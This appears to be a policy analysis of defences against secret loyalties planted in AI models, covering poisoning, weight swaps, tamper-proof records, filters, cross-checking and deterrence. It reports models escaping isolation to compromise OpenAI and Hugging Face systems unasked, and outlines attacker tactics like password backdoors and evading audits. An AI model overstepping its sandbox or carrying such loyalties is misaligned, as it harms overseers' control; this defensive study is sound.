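| Level | What the company does | What this rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan C | Audits the trained model | Loyalties that the audits can find | Replacing the model after its audit |
| Plan B | Also prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model or its system prompt | Replacing the audited model | Training in a loyalty that the audits miss |
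| Plan A | Also keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | Adding training data without leaving a record | Poison that arrives through normal channels and looks harmless |

In January 2026 Davidson suspected that the leading companies were at Plan C. He considers model swapping purely a computer security problem, because the swapped-in model is never audited and better audits would not help.

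Plan B forces the attacker to get a loyalty past the audits. Davidson expects this to be too weak in the long run, but it would let defenders work on the model after the attacker had finished with it. As an idea to test, he suggests that defenders could train ten passwords of their own into the model, then train them out again, in the hope that the attacker's unknown password stops working too.

Plan A would not stop an outsider who publishes poisoned web pages, because the company would collect the pages itself and record them faithfully. Investigators could later search that record for the cause of odd behaviour. The record would be more of an obstacle to an intruder, who would have to leave the poisoned data where investigators could find it. Davidson also worries about an attacker who gets hold of a half-trained model and uses it to design innocent-looking data for the rest of its training.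 He suggests that companies use data created during a training run only if they have checked it and know where it came from.

Davidson would put about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C. Plan A is the better defence, but if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, companies may have got no further than Plan B.

### What integrity would cost

To prevent model swaps, Banerjee and Aarne describe a system in which a company regularly compares the weights on its servers with a recorded checksum and requires a second person's approval before anyone deploys a new model. These measures are fairly cheap.

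Checking a model during training is much harder, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed value to compare them with. The company could save a snapshot at each step, but a model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so 100,000 snapshots would take up about 200 petabytes. A full record would also include the data and settings used at each step. The company could instead make training exactly repeatable, so that an auditor could rerun part of it and get the same weights. Banerjee and Aarne think both approaches need more research.

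One recommendation is to keep training data in storage that nobody can overwrite, with copies in several places and a log of every filter the company applied. The company would label each web page with its address and date, and synthetic text with the name of the model that wrote it. If that model later turned out to have a secret loyalty, the company could find all of its text in the training data of later models. Data from outside suppliers is harder to secure because suppliers have no established way to prove that nobody has tampered with it.

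Filters alone can't solve the problem. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and assume that 250 poisoned documents would be enough to plant a backdoor. If a filter catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker has to supply

250 / (1 − 0.999) = 250,000 documents

which is about 0.0003% of the text. The assumption stretches the result from Souly and colleagues' experiments to a model hundreds of times larger than any they trained. Even so, the calculation shows how little a very good filter might add to an attacker's work. A filter that also removed 1% of the harmless text would throw away a trillion useful tokens.

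The company can make attacks harder by keeping its filters secret and splitting the work on them between teams. It can also periodically add known poison to the data to check that the filters still catch it. But people who cannot see the whole system may build worse filters, and the few who can see it gain power over what the model learns. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their measures would slow companies down enough to discourage voluntary adoption.

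Banerjee and Aarne also recommend AI control, the opposite of full deference. For example, a company might let a coding agent work only on an isolated copy of its software. This could limit the harm from a secret loyalty that every earlier defence had missed, but they consider control the least developed of their approaches.

How much security a company needs depends on who might attack it. Banerjee and Aarne propose voluntary American standards with three levels:

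- The lowest would protect against about ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million.
- The middle level would protect against about 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million.
- The highest would protect against a leading state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 people working for several years and close to $1 billion.

The highest level requires technology that does not exist yet.

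Banerjee and Aarne also want American intelligence agencies to try to break into AI companies, while specialist firms try to poison models. They cite a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools to expose serious weaknesses in military networks. The poisoning exercises would use replicas, because damaging a real training run could waste millions of dollars. Participation would be voluntary at first and could become compulsory in the third year for companies with large federal contracts. They also propose three government research programmes and a centre where companies and security agencies could share information about attacks, with protection from antitrust law.

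### What companies and governments have promised

Anthropic has made some progress on preventing swaps. Its *Previous goals* explains the concern that very sophisticated attackers might alter its models after training to serve the attackers' own goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company has now built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights, and it runs on the systems that serve users. While building the prototype, Anthropic began digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one harmless fault. The prototype does not provide full protection, but Davidson's guess from January may no longer describe Anthropic well.

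Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 1, 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. This would be a step towards Plan A, though Anthropic does not promise in its published goal that the records will be tamper-proof.

Anthropic also had an AI process review a representative sample of its post-training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution. It stopped doing this routinely because the process found nothing that other reviews had missed, and a recent repeat found nothing either. These results are weak evidence against deliberate poisoning because the process looked for flagrant conflicts that Claude itself could recognise, while the poison in *Phantom Transfer* got past an AI judge that had a full description of the attack. Sampling poisoned documents is easier than recognising them. If 250 documents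 in a large dataset are poisoned, a random 1% sample has a 92% chance of including at least one.

OpenAI has concentrated on containing its models and documenting their risks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolating models during research, testing and monitoring them in internal use, and adding further protections after release. These safeguards could limit what a corrupted model can do, but they don't establish whether it is corrupt.

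Such safeguards have already failed at least once. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a cybersecurity test in which models running with reduced safeguards broke out of isolation and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. A secretly loyal model with the same abilities might tamper with the records meant to expose it. OpenAI wants governments to require developers, and the companies that host and use their models, to secure the systems they control.

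The American government has so far relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Each company is supposed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

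*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies agreed to in December. By December 31, each company should form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

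The auditors will assess whether the companies' controls work. Mascellino lists models' capabilities and alignment, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical threats among the things the controls should cover, but not tampering with weights or training data. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that auditors will also assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. An auditor could reasonably take that to include searching for planted loyalties, but a company could also hire an auditor who has never searched for them.

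### Checking one developer's model against another's

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that customers buy models from several companies and have the models check one another's work. Customers can do this without waiting for developers to improve their security.

Suppose a ministry asks three models the same question and accepts the majority's answer. If each model is corrupt with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are corrupt is

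3p² (1 − p) + p³

If p is 2%, this is about 0.12%, or one-seventeenth of the risk from relying on a single model. The chance of a corrupt majority decision is lower still, because two corrupt models would also have to give the same wrong answer, and they might not if their attackers had different aims.

The calculation depends on independence. Suppose all three developers buy data from the same firm, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker uses that firm to corrupt all three models. The chance that at least two are corrupt is then

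0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1%, nearly ten times as high. Adding a fourth or fifth developer that buys from the same firm could never bring the risk below 1%.

Besides sharing suppliers, developers collect text from the same web, so an attacker who poisons that text could affect several of them at once, though different filters and training methods provide some protection. The three models may also read the same web page while answering the ministry's question, and a malicious page could affect all of them, since the attacks in the Gray Swan benchmark worked well across different models.

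Records of where data came from would make cross-checking more useful, because a customer could choose developers with few suppliers in common. Cross-checking works better for finding a known kind of flaw in a program than for getting advice on a trade treaty, where honest models might disagree. It does not protect secrets, because if three models read a document, a spy needs only one of them to be corrupt to steal it.

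### Whether planted loyalties are easier to stop than misalignment

Banerjee argues that planted loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, and gives five reasons. Each has a serious weakness against an attacker who can study the defences.

If defenders know how somebody might plant a loyalty, they can rehearse the attack themselves and look for traces it leaves in a model. The attacker also needs some way to tell whether the loyalty took hold, and defenders might discover that test. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, because it shows only that a detection method might exist. The attacker can also rehearse, changing the method until the published tests find nothing, and the attacker's own test may depend on a password that defenders don't have. Rehearsal therefore largely favors whichever side acts last with knowledge of the other's methods. Keeping audit methods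 secret may help defenders, but it would also make it harder for outside experts to find mistakes in those methods.

A company can watch for people asking its AIs to help plant a secret loyalty. But an attacker could prepare the poisoned data elsewhere with a different model and bring only that data into the company, or hide the request in a file that an agent reads. Monitoring systems can also be compromised.

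Planted loyalties are also less likely than misalignment to affect every company's models at once, though shared data and suppliers weaken this argument.

Catching one attacker can prevent many attacks. A company that exposes a disloyal employee can dismiss them and train a new model with more confidence, while a company that finds accidental misalignment may get the same problem again from the same training methods. But the company has to identify the attacker, and knowing whom a model favours doesn't establish who made it loyal. An attacker could even frame a rival by making a model clumsily loyal to them. Banerjee accepts that states are harder to shut out, since a government that loses one agent can recruit another.

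Finally, auditors have a fairly short list of possible principals to test for, but an attacker can guess who is on it and choose someone who isn't.

Banerjee's comparison seems right for an attacker with limited access and only one attempt. It is much less convincing for a state that can practise on its own models for years. Accidental misalignment may be harder to describe, but unlike a planted loyalty, it isn't designed by someone who may have studied how the company audits its models.

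### Deterrence

Defenders don't have to make an attack impossible if they can make it unattractive. Using the earlier symbols, where V is the value of a working loyalty, p its chance of success, C the cost of getting caught and q the chance of that, an attack has a negative expected value when

q > p × V / C

Suppose a secret loyalty has a 10% chance of working, and the prize for a company's rival is worth five times the penalty for getting caught. A chance of getting caught above 50% (10% × 5) should then deter the rival. For somebody trying to take over a country, the prize might be worth 100 times the penalty. The threshold would then be 1,000%, so even certain detection wouldn't be enough. Cutting the loyalty's chance of working to 0.5% would lower the threshold to 50% and make deterrence possible again. Punishment can therefore deter commercial sabotage fairly well, but it works against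 a would-be dictator only alongside strong prevention.

Keeping training data and logs should make delegation safer, because an attacker then has to evade any better detection methods invented later as well as the ones in use today. The risk of being caught later matters less to an attacker who expects to be in power by then.

Deterrence also requires a credible punishment. Banerjee and Aarne note that the American law on economic espionage clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably charge other attackers under the main computer crime law, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has ruled on whether it covers employees who use their authorized access to corrupt a model. A foreign state's officers may never face a court, so their government would have to fear sanctions or retaliation, and the victim would need enough evidence to accuse that government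 publicly.

### Delay and competition

A company that spends more time on security may fall behind a rival that spends less. The risk depends on how far ahead the company is and how much the measures slow it down. A company with a three-month lead will keep it for 30 months if it works 10% slower than its closest rival, but for only six months if it works at half the rival's speed. Comparing weights with a checksum would hardly slow the company down, while moving all research onto isolated networks might slow it noticeably.

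In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built trial environments to measure how much such networks would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some of its models in isolation soon.

Anthropic thinks its AI could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, or at least speed it up dramatically, as soon as early 2027, before its July 1, 2027 target date for a broad security upgrade. Keeping records is especially urgent because a company cannot create them afterwards. If it starts recording which model wrote its training data only when it becomes suspicious, it will know little about the data behind the models it already depends on.

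Companies are somewhat willing to slow down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes new safeguards as guiding the pace of its work, after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its Astra model might have reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI has since called for developers and governments to act jointly on the pace of frontier development. Anthropic plans to either publish a proposal on the subject by January 15, 2027, or explain by then why it hasn't. Joint action would help because each company could then put time and money into security without falling behind the others.

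The White House has put more emphasis on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The public may be more patient. In a September poll reported by The Straits Times, 55% of Americans said slowing AI development would be good.

An organisation that uses AI but doesn't develop it has an easier choice than a developer. A bank can buy the newest model and still have people check its payments. The bank gives up some of the savings, but it doesn't have to slow anyone's research.

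### Evidence to require before delegating more

OpenAI's idea of requiring documentation before training continues could also apply to delegation. Before an organisation stopped checking some part of an AI's work, it would have to explain in writing why a corrupted model could not do unacceptable harm there. The evidence should be stronger where mistakes are harder to notice or undo.

| Next step | Evidence to have first |
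|---|---|
| People check only a sample of the AI's work | Reviewers catch most of the errors that testers secretly plant in it |
| The AI gets access to sensitive systems | The deployed weights match the audited ones, nobody can change the system prompt or memory unnoticed, and adaptive attackers rarely hijack it |
| Another AI takes over most of the checking | The two models have different developers and few shared suppliers, and the checker also catches planted errors |
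| The AI helps to build its successor | Tamper-proof records identify the source of all training data, and defenders reliably catch skilled teams who try to plant loyalties |
| The AI makes irreversible decisions alone | All of the above, plus good evidence against a standing loyalty and a tested way to stop the AI and carry on without it |

Davidson describes an exercise for testing defences against skilled attackers. One team settles on its filters and audits, and another tries to plant a loyalty that gets past them. If the attackers fail, they get more help, such as the ability to add large amounts of data, knowledge of the defences, or access to the half-trained model. When they succeed, the defenders improve their methods and the exercise starts again. A company could use the results to estimate how much access an attacker needs and compare that with the access its own security allows.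 Davidson suggests starting with the easiest attack, a password that removes safeguards.

Reviewers would be fairly easy to test, and a bank could do it this month. Nobody has the evidence needed for the last step for any model, because there is no reliable test for a standing loyalty. An organisation that upgraded its model every few months would also have to repeat most of the tests after each upgrade or go back to checking more of the work.
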